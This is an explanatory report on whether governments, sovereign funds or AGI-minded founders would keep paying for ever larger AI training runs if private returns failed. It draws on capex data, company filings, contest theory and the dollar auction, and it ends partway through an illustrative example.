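# Strategic, National-Security and Ideological Funding of AI Scaling

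## Why scaling might stop for lack of profit, and who else could pay

Since about 2020, AI companies have made their models more capable in large part by training them with more computing power, or compute, and each increase has cost much more than the one before. Private investors have paid because they expect the models to earn the money back. Strategic, national-security and ideological funding comes from people and institutions with some other reason to pay, such as a government that wants a military lead over a rival, or a founder who thinks that building artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do) matters more than what it earns. The question is whether such funding would keep training runs growing if private investors gave up. This is hypothetical, because as of December 2026 private returns have not failed.

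### What a training run needs, and what it costs

A language model is a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The model first learns to predict enormous quantities of text, then practises tasks whose answers a computer can check. A frontier training run produces a model at or near the limit of current capability. By outside estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Two years later, xAI trained Grok 3 at Colossus, a data centre with more than 100,000 of the faster H100 chips and a power demand of around 300 megawatts. Another tenfold step could take over a million chips and more than a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. A lab also needs researchers, who need their own compute to test each new idea in smaller runs before using it in a large one.

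Each equal gain in how well a model predicts text requires multiplying compute by a constant factor, so the cost multiplies too. One common explanation is that large models still lack the rare material, first things that appear once in a hundred billion words, then things that appear once in a trillion. Cheaper chips offset some of the cost, since a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year as it did the year before. But the compute in a frontier training system grew about 3.5-fold a year between 2022 and 2026, and bigger budgets made up the difference.

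"The cost of AI" can mean the cost of the final training run, of all a lab's research compute, or of the data centres. The final run costs the least. A system of 100,000 H100 chips cost about $4 billion to $5 billion to build in 2024, but a run occupies it for only three or four months. If the system lasts four years, the run uses up about $330 million of that, before power and salaries. A lab's total research compute costs more because it also includes experiments, abandoned runs and smaller models. The data centres cost the most, but they also serve customers. For instance, SpaceX trains Grok 5 at Colossus II while renting capacity there and at the original Colossus to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's share prospectus, as quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). Company accounts rarely separate the three costs. The research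 firm Sacra puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense at $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a figure that combines training models and running them for customers.

The funding gap, the part of a project's cost that its expected commercial return does not cover, would depend on the size of the run. A funder who wanted one more run of today's size would not have to replace the whole industry's spending on data centres, and might even benefit from a bust by renting idle chips. For a run ten times larger, nobody would have built the data centre, and the funder would have to pay for the whole building for years with few tenants to share the cost.

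### The economic wall

The economic wall is the point at which the next step in scaling is possible but no longer earns back its cost. The argument that scaling will end there has few steps:

1. The cost of each step in scaling grows exponentially.
2. The revenue that each step brings in does not keep up.
3. Investors who want a return therefore withdraw.
4. So scaling stops.

Premise 1 has the best support. A 2026 training system, with 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, costs roughly $22 billion to $28 billion, and the cost of such systems has been growing about 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The richest technology companies could just about afford $140 billion, but any company seems unlikely to find $770 billion for a single system unless AI has by then become a transformative commercial success. Without that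 success, the pace cannot last much beyond 2029. A product that is mildly useful to everyone in the world earns a technology giant something like $100 billion a year, which is too little to support trillion-dollar budgets, but a modest share of the world's wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars a year, would be enough.

If AI spending stopped growing, scaling would slow rather than stop, because a fixed budget buys more compute as chips get cheaper. Compute would double about every two years, instead of every six or seven months. The compute used by frontier systems is on course to grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. On a flat budget, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. That date is uncertain. It might come about three years sooner if chip makers' margins shrank, and spending would probably creep up as more firms adopted AI. But chip makers fund their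 research from sales, so a plateau in AI spending could also slow the improvement of chips.

Premise 2 is a forecast about markets, and the least certain part of the argument. One reason to believe it is that the supply of human-written text may run short towards the end of the decade, which would reduce how much extra compute improves models. Another is that competition can pass the gains on to customers. But the relation between compute and prediction doesn't determine how much a somewhat better model is worth. A small gain in reliability might be worth very little, or it might let a firm hand a whole job to the model.

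The move from premise 3 to the conclusion depends on something unstated, namely that nobody else pays.

Epoch AI gives another reason to expect a slowdown, which applies even if returns do not disappoint. Nobody knows how much revenue the next thousandfold increase in compute would bring in, so investors prefer to scale up in stages and wait at each one to see how much the new models bring in. The waits get longer as the projects get bigger. A lab can rent a few hundred chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A new data centre takes one to two years, a very large one with its own power plant two to three, and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI's best guess in mid-2025 was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. This estimate is for a lab's total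 stock of compute. The compute used in training runs could grow faster than the total for a year or two if the lab gave them a larger share of it.

Epoch AI concedes that lead times can be shortened, since xAI built Colossus in 122 days, and that the effect might be much smaller than its best guess. The argument is also weaker for non-commercial funders, because much of the delay comes from investors waiting for evidence of returns. A funder who did not care about returns would have no reason to wait, but would still need the power plants and chip factories.

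### Where private money stands at the end of 2026

Most of the money for data centres comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run very large ones. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta are on course for more than $720 billion of capital expenditure (capex, here mostly data centres and chips) in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a forecast of only $632 billion for five companies in 2029. The analysts' consensus for the four companies in 2027 is $1.04 trillion, according to a 5 November note by the investment bank Jefferies, as reported in a Chinese news item, 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026).

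Until this year the hyperscalers as a group could pay for all this from their operating cash flow. A separate Epoch AI analysis of the quarterly accounts of those four companies and Oracle found that operating cash flow was growing about 23% a year and capex about 70%. At those rates, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's capex already exceeds its cash flow, while Microsoft's would not until 2028 on its current trend. On 2 December S&P Global Market Intelligence, a financial data firm, reported that analysts expect the five companies' capex to exceed their operating cash flow in each of the fiscal years 2026, 2027 and 2028. Another Chinese report, 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026), gives the details. After the October results, analysts raised their capex forecasts for the three years by $189 billion but their cash-flow forecasts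 by only $102 billion. The companies will have to borrow or raise the difference, and forecasts of their combined net debt for fiscal 2027 have risen from $231 billion in August to $311 billion.

A company can spend more cash than it takes in and still make a profit, because it pays for a data centre at once but charges the cost against profit over the years it uses the building. Epoch AI notes that all five companies remain profitable, increasingly so. The forecast debt of $311 billion is also little more than half of what the five expected to take in from operations in 2025 alone. An earlier study, S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), divides investment booms into four phases, "build, stretch, overshoot and digest". It puts the turn at the point where the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it, which is roughly the economic wall. In September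 S&P Global did not think the boom yet had the fragile financing of the dot-com years, and said the main risk was a shift to debt before returns had justified the spending. That shift has since begun. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 for six hyperscalers (the five and SpaceX), and ChannelWise, reporting on the same research, adds that the agency projects no recovery until 2029. Lenders will now have more influence than they did when the companies were spending their own cash.

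Christopher Wood, a strategist at Jefferies, thinks the lenders will end the boom. He argues, according to 龙's *Jefferies警告“2008时刻”*, that OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the $2.34 trillion that customers have contracted to pay four large cloud companies, which are in effect giving two loss-making customers unsecured credit. S&P later put the two labs' share at 40%. Wood also calculates that paper gains on stakes in AI start-ups equal all of the past year's growth in hyperscaler profits. This is a fair warning about headline profits, though Epoch AI's finding rests on operating income, which excludes such gains. The credit market has begun to support his view. By October the five hyperscalers had issued $229 billion of bonds in 2026, against $108 billion in all of 2025, and the extra interest that Amazon, Google and Meta pay over the government's rate had risen by about 0.15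 percentage points since June. According to 金融界, the Jefferies note of 5 November reports that such premiums on company bonds and the price of insurance against default have both risen markedly of late, and that there is less appetite for financing AI projects. Wood thought in November that the spending race might peak in 2026, or at least go through a mid-cycle correction.

Wood's description fits OpenAI better than it fits Anthropic. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) cites press reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13 billion in 2025. Anthropic published its accounts this autumn to sell shares. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. After a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, it made an operating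 loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on the high price of compute on short contracts. Excluding stock-based pay and some charitable charges, its margin was 15%. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) calculates that it generated about $3.45 billion of cash after capex in the first half of the year. Anthropic has therefore not hit an economic wall, although its growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million.

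Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), a note by the investment firm AdValorem, puts $69.8 billion of this in the twelve months from the end of September, about a year's revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. Nearly half of the total falls before the end of 2030. About $214 billion is conditional or can be terminated, which leaves roughly $680 billion that Anthropic has to pay regardless of customer demand. It held $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. These contracts don't fit well with Epoch AI's picture of investors who increase spending one step at a time and reassess after each step. If returns failed, Anthropic might keep spending for some time because the contracts required it, and an observer could easily think it was doing so for strategic reasons.

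Investors knew all this when they bought the shares in November. Anthropic had proposed a range of $70 to $78 a share but sold at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, the largest sum ever for a company going public (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and the shares closed 17% higher on their first day. The $1.5 trillion valuation was still well below the expected $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion that Tully had reported three weeks earlier. Private money for scaling was still available at the end of 2026, though lenders had grown warier, and the people providing it expected to be repaid.

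If scaling no longer looked profitable, several groups might still pay for it. National governments could fund training runs directly, and their militaries and intelligence agencies could fund them as customers. Public authorities could lower the cost with cheap power, land, quick permits, tax breaks or loan guarantees. The Gulf states could draw on their sovereign wealth funds, state-owned investment funds built largely from oil and gas revenue, and China could use central and local government money. Founders and investors who think AGI is worth having whatever it earns might also keep paying, and some of them control their companies. For example, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its seven founders holds 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters.

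## When a funder who is not seeking profit keeps paying

An investor who wants a return pays for the next training run if the expected return at least covers the cost. A funder with a strategic or ideological motive counts something else as well, and pays if

R + S ≥ C

where C is the cost of the run, R is its expected commercial return, and S is what the run is worth to the funder apart from the money. For a funder who wants to win a race, S = Δp × V. V is the value the funder places on winning, and Δp is how much the run raises the funder's chance of winning. Economists use nearly the same formula for lawsuits, patent races and wars. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, writes a contender's payoff as the probability of winning times the prize, minus the cost. The rule here adds R because a lab can sell access to a model even if somebody else wins the race.

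### Putting numbers on the terms

C should include only costs the funder can still avoid. If a lab is already contracted to pay for compute whether or not it trains, the only cost of using that compute for training is the rent the lab could have earned by leasing the compute to someone else.

R is a forecast about markets, and it includes any hope of making money by dominating the market later. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, thinks the investment race may partly come from a belief that a few companies with the best technology will end up with most of the market (BIS, 2026). That is a commercial motive, so including it in S as well would count it twice.

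V is the difference between winning and losing, which can be much larger than the difference between winning and the present. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, argues that large firms see falling behind as a threat to their existence and overinvesting as only a financial loss. UChicago Harris (2026) describes a model in which firms keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them anyway. The best evidence of a funder's V is probably what it pays, and speeches about the importance of AI are much weaker evidence. A government that covers a $60 billion loss for what it believes is one extra percentage point in its chance of winning must value winning over losing at $6 trillion or more.

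Δp is the hardest to estimate. Contest theorists use a function that turns each side's spending into a probability of winning, which Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2012) compare to a factory's production function. In the simplest version, the lottery form, a contender's chance equals its share of all spending. If two rivals have each spent $500 billion and one spends another $100 billion, its chance rises from 50% to 54.5%. If each side's chance is instead proportional to the square root of its spending, the chance rises only to 52.3%, and if good ideas matter far more than compute, it hardly rises at all. A race to AGI would happen only once, so nobody could check which version was right.

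An ideological funder may simply want AGI to exist, no matter who builds it. For such a funder, Δp is the change in the chance that anybody builds AGI, so a well-funded rival makes the funder's own contribution less necessary. Rivalry can therefore be a reason for this funder to save the money, even though it motivates a government to pay.

### Moving the wall and removing it

Suppose, for illustration, that a training run costs $100 billion and will return $40 billion. Private investors refuse because they would lose $60 billion. A funder who values being first at $10 trillion pays if the run raises its chance of being first by at least 0.6 percentage points, since 0.6% of $10 trillion is $60 billion. If the next run costs $1 trillion and returns $60 billion, the funding gap is $940 billion, and the same funder needs a gain of at least 9.4 percentage points.

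So the economic wall moves. Private investors stop before the first run, while the strategic funder may well pay for it and stop before the second, though it might pay for that one too. The second run costs ten times as much and here needs almost sixteen times the gain, but if the funder thinks this trillion-dollar run is the one that will produce AGI, 9.4 points could seem a modest requirement. The rule doesn't require Δp to shrink as runs get bigger.

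But no run can raise a probability by more than 100 points, so S can never exceed V. If a third run cost $10 trillion and returned $80 billion, it would have to raise the probability of winning by 99.2 points to justify the funding, turning almost certain defeat into almost certain victory. If a run's cost exceeded its return by more than V, no belief about the race would justify paying for it unless the funder raised V.

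Raising V helps less than one might expect. A funder who values being first at $100 trillion needs only 0.94 points from the trillion-dollar run, but each tenfold increase in V pays for only about one more tenfold increase in cost. If training costs keep growing at their recent pace, someone who cares ten times as much about winning would give up only about 2.7 years later. Removing the wall altogether would require S to grow as fast as C indefinitely, though moving it might be enough if AGI lay between the old position and the new one.

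The funder also needs enough money to pay for the run. Someone who believes that AGI will settle the future of the world may put V so high that R + S exceeds C for any run anyone could build. Such a price-insensitive funder, whose willingness to pay changes little when the expected financial return falls, is limited mainly by budget. The budget has to cover more than the funding gap because builders need to be paid before revenue from customers arrives, although the funder may be able to borrow against that revenue. For the trillion-dollar run, paying early adds little to the budget needed, since customers would cover only 6% of the cost.

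### What a rival does to the calculation

Suppose two governments each have a 50% chance of being first and each value being first at $10 trillion. Each can cover the $60 billion funding gap for a run. Doing so raises a government's chance by 5 percentage points if the other doesn't pay, but leaves the odds at 50–50 if both pay. The table gives each side's gain or loss, in billions of dollars, compared with neither paying.

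| | B does not pay | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| A does not pay | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −500, B: +440 |
| A pays | A: +440, B: −500 | A: −60, B: −60 |

A and B are each $440 billion better off paying, whatever the other does. So both pay, their odds don't change, and each loses $60 billion. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the framework Goswami uses for the big technology firms.

Unchanged odds do not show that Δp was zero or that the money was wasted, because either government would have lost 5 points by stopping alone. Δp is the difference between the funder's chance if it pays and its chance if it does not, so it depends on how the rival would respond. If B is going to pay in any case, A's Δp is 5 points. If B would pay only in reply to A, then A gains nothing by going first, and both would do better to wait. A government therefore needs to know whether its rival would pay anyway or only in response,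 which is hard to tell from outside.

Whether a race stops also depends on what each side knows about its rival. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms whose advances raise the risk of disaster, and note that the model may also apply to states. The race ends at a definite point if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, but it can sustain itself indefinitely if the news travels too slowly. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs that publish every finding immediately cannot get ahead of each other, so they have no contest motive (in this report's terms, their Δp is zero).

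In the lottery form, Corchón's formula gives an equilibrium in which two equal rivals each spend a quarter of the prize, or half of it between them. At that point, one more dollar of spending adds one dollar to expected winnings. With a $10 trillion prize, each side spends $2.5 trillion and has the same 50% chance of winning as if both had spent nothing. If spending has only half as much influence on the outcome (an exponent of one half in the formula), each side spends half as much. If the bigger spender is certain to win, two evenly matched rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth, on average, according to Konrad's *Dynamic Contests* (2010).

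These results apply to rivals who are level, so they don't show that a huge prize must bring huge spending. Konrad describes a race in which the first player to win a given number of battles takes the prize. Suppose one player needs one more victory and the other needs two. If the bigger spender always wins a battle, the player who is behind gives up, because winning the next battle would only make the two level again, and spending in the fight that followed would use up the prize's value. In the lottery form, the leader has three quarters of the prize at stake in the next battle and the other player only a quarter, so together they spend about 19% of the prize on that battle, compared with 50% if they were level. *To Fight or to Give Up?*, a study of contests with a deadline, likewise finds that effort collapses quickly once one side takes the lead, and that a bigger prize does not necessarily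 increase total effort.

A government might therefore spend most when the race looks close, and much less when its labs are far ahead or far behind. Konrad adds that the discouragement is weaker when the players win something in each battle. AI labs earn revenue from each new model, so even a lab that has fallen behind has a reason to train the next one.

Private companies already behave somewhat like this without any strategic money. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models them as contestants for a few dominant positions. Using data from company accounts and disclosed deals, it estimates that investment is about 1.5 times the level best for society, and about three times that level where demand responds less to price. These estimates depend on the model, and they do not mean that each firm expects to lose money. But a related BIS calculation suggests that the sector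 as a whole could lose money if AI disappointed, because each firm had spent to keep up with the others.

### The dollar auction

The R + S rule considers one step at a time, which can lead a funder into serious mistakes. Economist Martin Shubik's *The Dollar Auction game* (1971) illustrates the problem with a party game. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid and gets nothing. Suppose one player has bid 95 cents and the other a dollar. The first can stop and lose 95 cents, or bid $1.05 and, if that wins, lose only 5 cents. So the first player bids again, and then the second faces the same choice. Shubik reports that the two players together often paid between three and five dollars, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011).

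In the rule's terms, the next bid costs 10 cents more, R is zero and V is one dollar. The bid is worth making if there is at least a 10% chance that the other player will give up. The 95 cents are gone either way, so they do not affect the decision. This condition can hold at every step, even as the total rises above the value of the prize. Similarly, a government that valued being first at $10 trillion could end up spending more than that through a series of individually sensible decisions.

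O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, argues that sensible players would never get into this position if each knows how much the other has. If both have $2.50 and bid in steps of five cents, the first player should open with 60 cents and the second should not bid. A player who has already bid $1.55 can go to the limit of $2.50 for another 95 cents, which is worth paying for a dollar, so whoever reaches $1.55 first has in effect won. A player who has bid 60 cents can get there for another 95 cents, while a player who has bid nothing would have to pay $1.55, more than the dollar is worth. O'Neill therefore sees escalation as a sign that the bidders are making a mistake. Leininger (1989) confirmed the result but found a more general version of the game in which rational players can escalate.

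O'Neill's argument depends on working backwards from a known limit. *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2010) removes the limit and finds that never bidding is then not an equilibrium, because if nobody else bids, anyone can win the dollar cheaply. *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) also drops the limit and finds many equilibria. In one, nobody challenges the first bid, because a challenge would start an expensive bidding war. If the prize is a dollar and bids rise in five-cent steps, the player who is behind in that war bids again with a probability of 90%. Each bid therefore has a 10% chance of going unchallenged, which is just enough to make it worth its cost. The bidders may escalate simply because they failed to coordinate on the peaceful outcome, and on average the auctioneer still collects no more than a dollar.

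This equilibrium probably doesn't fully explain what Shubik saw. If each bid had a 90% chance of being followed by another, only about one fight in twenty would bring in three dollars, yet Shubik called such totals not uncommon. The party guests seem to have escalated more than the equilibrium predicts, though Shubik did recommend playing when spirits were high.

Budgets can also decide who wins. *Jump Bidding and Budget Constraints in All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2006) considers two bidders who take turns and can raise only by a small fixed amount. The one with the larger budget wins almost at once, even if the other values the prize far more. The poorer bidder would have to drop out near its limit, so it has no reason to make the bid before that, or the one before that, and so on back to the start. If bidders may make large jumps, the outcome usually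 depends on the smaller of each bidder's budget and valuation. A rich government could in principle deter a rival by having the money, while spending hardly any of it. But both sides would have to know each other's budgets and believe that the money is available for AI, and governments can rarely be sure of either.

The analogy with AI breaks down in several places:

- The loser of the auction gets nothing. The runner-up in AI has a model it can sell and data centres it can rent out, so it has less reason to throw good money after bad. *Search Contests* (2026) points out that the prize for AI labs is not fixed, and that more than one firm can profit.
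- A higher bid always puts the bidder in front. A bigger training run may disappoint.
- Everyone knows what a dollar is worth, and the auctioneer announces the winner. Funders disagree about V, and there may be no moment at which anyone has clearly won. oiip's *The Great AI Game*, from an Austrian foreign-policy institute, observes that open models keep catching up with the frontier within months. That lowers the value of being first, at least for countries content to be a little behind. The same text treats the contest between the United States and China as a real winner-takes-all race.
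- Party guests can afford to pay several times the value of a dollar. Few funders could pay even a tenth of $10 trillion, so many of them would run out of money long before they had overpaid.

The last difference may matter most for scaling. Escalation can continue without limit only if bidders can always afford the next bid, and they soon run out of money when each bid costs several times as much as the one before.

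### When strategic money arrives as revenue

So far R has come from ordinary customers and S from funders with other motives, but actual payments can be hard to classify this way. A defence ministry that buys access to a model wants a useful service, and may also want the lab to survive and train the next model. If it spends enough, the lab makes a profit, private investors stay, and the accounts show no funding gap.

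Something similar already happens between companies. BIS describes circular financing, in which chip makers and hyperscalers take stakes in AI labs and the labs commit to buying their chips or computing power, so the money invested comes back as revenue. These investors hope for a profit, while a ministry does not have to, but in both cases the revenue depends partly on the buyer wanting to keep the seller in business.

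The reply is right about the accounts. But we can still, in principle, identify the strategic part of the money as what the ministry would not have paid a lab with no plans for a bigger model. That part belongs in S, and the rest is ordinary demand. If the ministry later lost interest in the race, only the ordinary demand would remain, and a lab that had looked healthy could be on the wrong side of the wall.

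Buying services is also an expensive way to pay for training. In the first run of the example, the gap is $60 billion. If the lab spends half its revenue on serving the customer, the ministry has to buy $120 billion of services to close the gap. A $60 billion grant would also close it, so buying services makes sense mainly for a ministry that wants them anyway.

Strategic money has the most influence close to the wall. If the $100 billion run would return $95 billion, a funder who supplied the missing $5 billion would decide whether the run went ahead. With a V of $10 trillion, a gain of only 0.05 percentage points would justify that spending. Several funders could also share a gap that none would cover alone, such as a government and a wealthy founder who wanted the same lab to win. But each would prefer the other to pay, so the money might not appear even if their combined S was large enough.

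### What remains of the economic-wall argument

Strategic funding affects the argument's three premises and its conclusion differently.

1. The cost of each step grows exponentially. This survives, because a government or a believer needs the same chips and power as anyone else. It is also the reason why even a very large V moves the wall only a few years.
2. Revenue does not keep up. If this is true of ordinary customers, strategic funding leaves it true. As a claim about all of a lab's revenue, it needs the further assumption that no strategic buyer makes up the difference.
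3. Investors who want a return therefore withdraw. This needs the assumption that nobody protects them from the loss, since an investor with a government guarantee or a large government contract may be happy to stay. Competition for market share could also keep firms investing for a while after the industry as a whole had begun to lose money.
4. So scaling stops. This does not follow without a further assumption, that nobody has both a strong enough motive to cover the funding gap and enough money to do it. For a run costing $100 billion, that assumption could easily be false. At some higher cost it has to be true, because budgets are finite.

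## Founders and investors who see AGI as a decisive prize

The people who run AI companies are good candidates to keep paying for AI scaling after ordinary investors stop. Several have said publicly that the cost of reaching AGI hardly matters to them, and some control enough votes that outside shareholders could not overrule them.

### What they have said

In the best-known remark of this kind, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he did not care whether the company burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year (Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024)). His two conditions were that OpenAI stayed on course to create far more value for society than it spent, and that it could "figure out a way to pay the bills". The first condition concerns value that OpenAI might never collect as revenue, so it counts towards S in the R + S rule. The second is a budget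 constraint, since OpenAI could still run out of money.

In January 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman appeared at the White House with Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle to announce Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre venture. That August, he told reporters to expect OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centres before long, and said he hoped to invent a new kind of financial instrument to pay for them, according to Insurance Journal.

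Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, said on a podcast in September 2025 that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the bigger risk (Lazarus, 2025, *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*). He argued that if a company planned for superintelligence in five years and it arrived in three, the company would be out of position for the most important technology in history. He also said a collapse of the AI boom was "definitely a possibility".

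Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sounds much more cautious about money, although he expects AGI sooner than most people do. In February 2026 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that his hunch was that what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre would arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and at that rate it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But Amodei said he would not buy enough compute for $1 trillion of revenue, because if only $800 billion arrived, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. When the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that a competitor might buy it, Amodei answered that the extra compute would bring some gain, but that the competitor might go bankrupt first. He had the impression that some rivals had never "written down the spreadsheet".

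Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, has talked mainly about how large AI will become. In May 2026 he forecast that digital intelligence would exceed the sum of human intelligence within five years, and that the economy would double in five or six. In its share prospectus that month, SpaceX set a goal of launching 100 gigawatts of AI computing capacity into orbit every year. Someone who believes these forecasts could justify spending enormous sums on commercial grounds alone.

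### Three beliefs that could outlast a bad return, or not

Some founders and investors believe that whoever builds AGI first will take most of the profit. Zuckerberg's worry about being late to the most valuable technology in history is similar. The winner-take-most belief counts towards R and should fade if the profits fail to appear. Amodei instead expects three or four successful AI companies, as in cloud computing, because entry is expensive and the models differ from one another. If he is right, a company can profit without being first and has less reason to overspend on the race.

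Another belief is that AGI will shape the future so deeply that financial returns are irrelevant. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". When it began taking outside investment in 2019, it advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) quotes both statements. Of the three beliefs, this one would best survive commercial disappointment, because someone who thinks money may soon lose its meaning has little reason to stop scaling when a training run earns 5% less than it cost.

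The remaining belief is that a safety-minded lab must not fall behind. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei left OpenAI partly because he thought it paid too little attention to safety. But a safety-minded lab that drops out leaves the frontier to others, and Anthropic acts accordingly. In February 2026 it relaxed a commitment to pause work on potentially dangerous models, and would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own.

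This motive depends on what rivals do. If every other lab stopped at the economic wall, Anthropic would have little reason to go past it alone. But the motive would be as strong as ever, whatever the return, if even one reckless lab or one government carried on.

### Sincerity and sales talk

A founder who is raising money gains from sounding certain that AGI is near and that the company will do whatever it takes to build it. At the dinner where Altman talked of trillions, he also made an ordinary business case, though for unusually large sums: he predicted "huge profits" and called continued investment "very rational". SpaceX estimated the market for AI at $26.5 trillion a year in its prospectus, but $22.7 trillion of that was a third party's estimate of the whole digital economy in 2026.

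The emphasis also changes with the audience. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety in its prospectus because it wants to sound like a normal company to investors. So public statements may exaggerate a founder's ideological motive to one audience and hide it from another.

Remarks that could harm the speaker are better evidence. The 2019 notice might have frightened investors away, though it could also have impressed them, and it would have been useful in a lawsuit. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. That makes it hard to believe they are mainly after personal wealth, but someone who gives away their own money can still refuse to let their company lose money.

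OpenAI's early years come closest to a real test of whether donations can fund frontier AI. It relied on donations at first, but its directors soon realised these would not be enough. In 2019 they moved the operating business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion, and Microsoft's commitment later rose to as much as $13 billion. The nonprofit's new mission statement no longer mentioned freedom from financial return. OpenAI's founders may have been entirely sincere, but they could not raise enough in donations, even though frontier AI then cost a small fraction of the $22 billion or more that a single training system costs now.

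### What investment data can reveal about belief

One can look at what founders' companies spend instead of what founders say. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) ask how much more productive AI would have to be to justify this spending.

They take the capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was $155 billion in 2022 and which they estimate will reach $1.09 trillion in 2027. They assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year, and that the spending in 2022 only replaced what wore out. The five companies therefore started with $620 billion of equipment (155 ÷ 0.25). In the model, the profitable amount of equipment rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity jumps by a factor b, the companies have to build up from $620 billion to b times $620 billion,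 and then replace a quarter of that larger stock in each of the next three years. Their total spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, so in billions of dollars

620 × (b − 0.75) + 3 × 0.25 × 620 × b = 2,452

which gives b ≈ 2.7. The companies are investing as if AI had become about 2.7 times as productive. If the true jump is smaller, the last dollars they invest lose money.

The paper then assumes a 50% chance in each of two years of another jump of the same size. With one more jump, investment by these companies eventually settles at about $1.2 trillion a year, and with two at about $3.2 trillion. If there is no further jump, which has a 25% chance, investment falls to $441 billion, well under half of the 2027 level. Anyone who wanted to maintain the 2027 level for non-commercial reasons would have to cover a gap of roughly $650 billion a year.

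None of this shows that the companies have a non-commercial motive. The calculation assumes that they invest for profit, so it would count any other motive as a belief about productivity. If a fifth of the spending came from founders who wanted AGI regardless of what it earned, the same calculation for the other four fifths would give a jump of about 2.2. Spending suggests that R and S together cover the cost, but it doesn't show how much each contributes.

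Wachter and Wachter give two other explanations for heavy spending. Managers may be collectively too optimistic, as they were when they laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Or competition for market share may be driving too much investment, as the BIS model also implies.

The results for individual companies don't point to founder conviction either. Meta, which Zuckerberg controls, invests as if productivity had risen 2.5-fold, compared with 3.6-fold for Microsoft, which no founder controls. If belief were driving the totals, a believer's company should stand out, but Meta doesn't. The comparison is weak, though, because these numbers depend heavily on how much each company happened to spend in 2022.

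Optimism is especially hard to distinguish from ideology. In the paper's interpretation, Amodei's "country of geniuses" would add about $52 trillion a year to output, more than even its most extreme scenario. Somebody who expects that has an enormous R and will keep investing for a while after more cautious investors have left. The difference would show only later, if the revenue failed to arrive, because an optimist should then stop investing while an ideological funder would continue.

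### How a belief turns into a training run

Labs have to decide how much compute to buy a year or two before they know what customers will want, so the decision depends heavily on the founder's expectations. In a simplified example from Amodei, a lab spends $100 billion a year on compute, half to serve customers and half for training. The half that serves customers brings in $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion.

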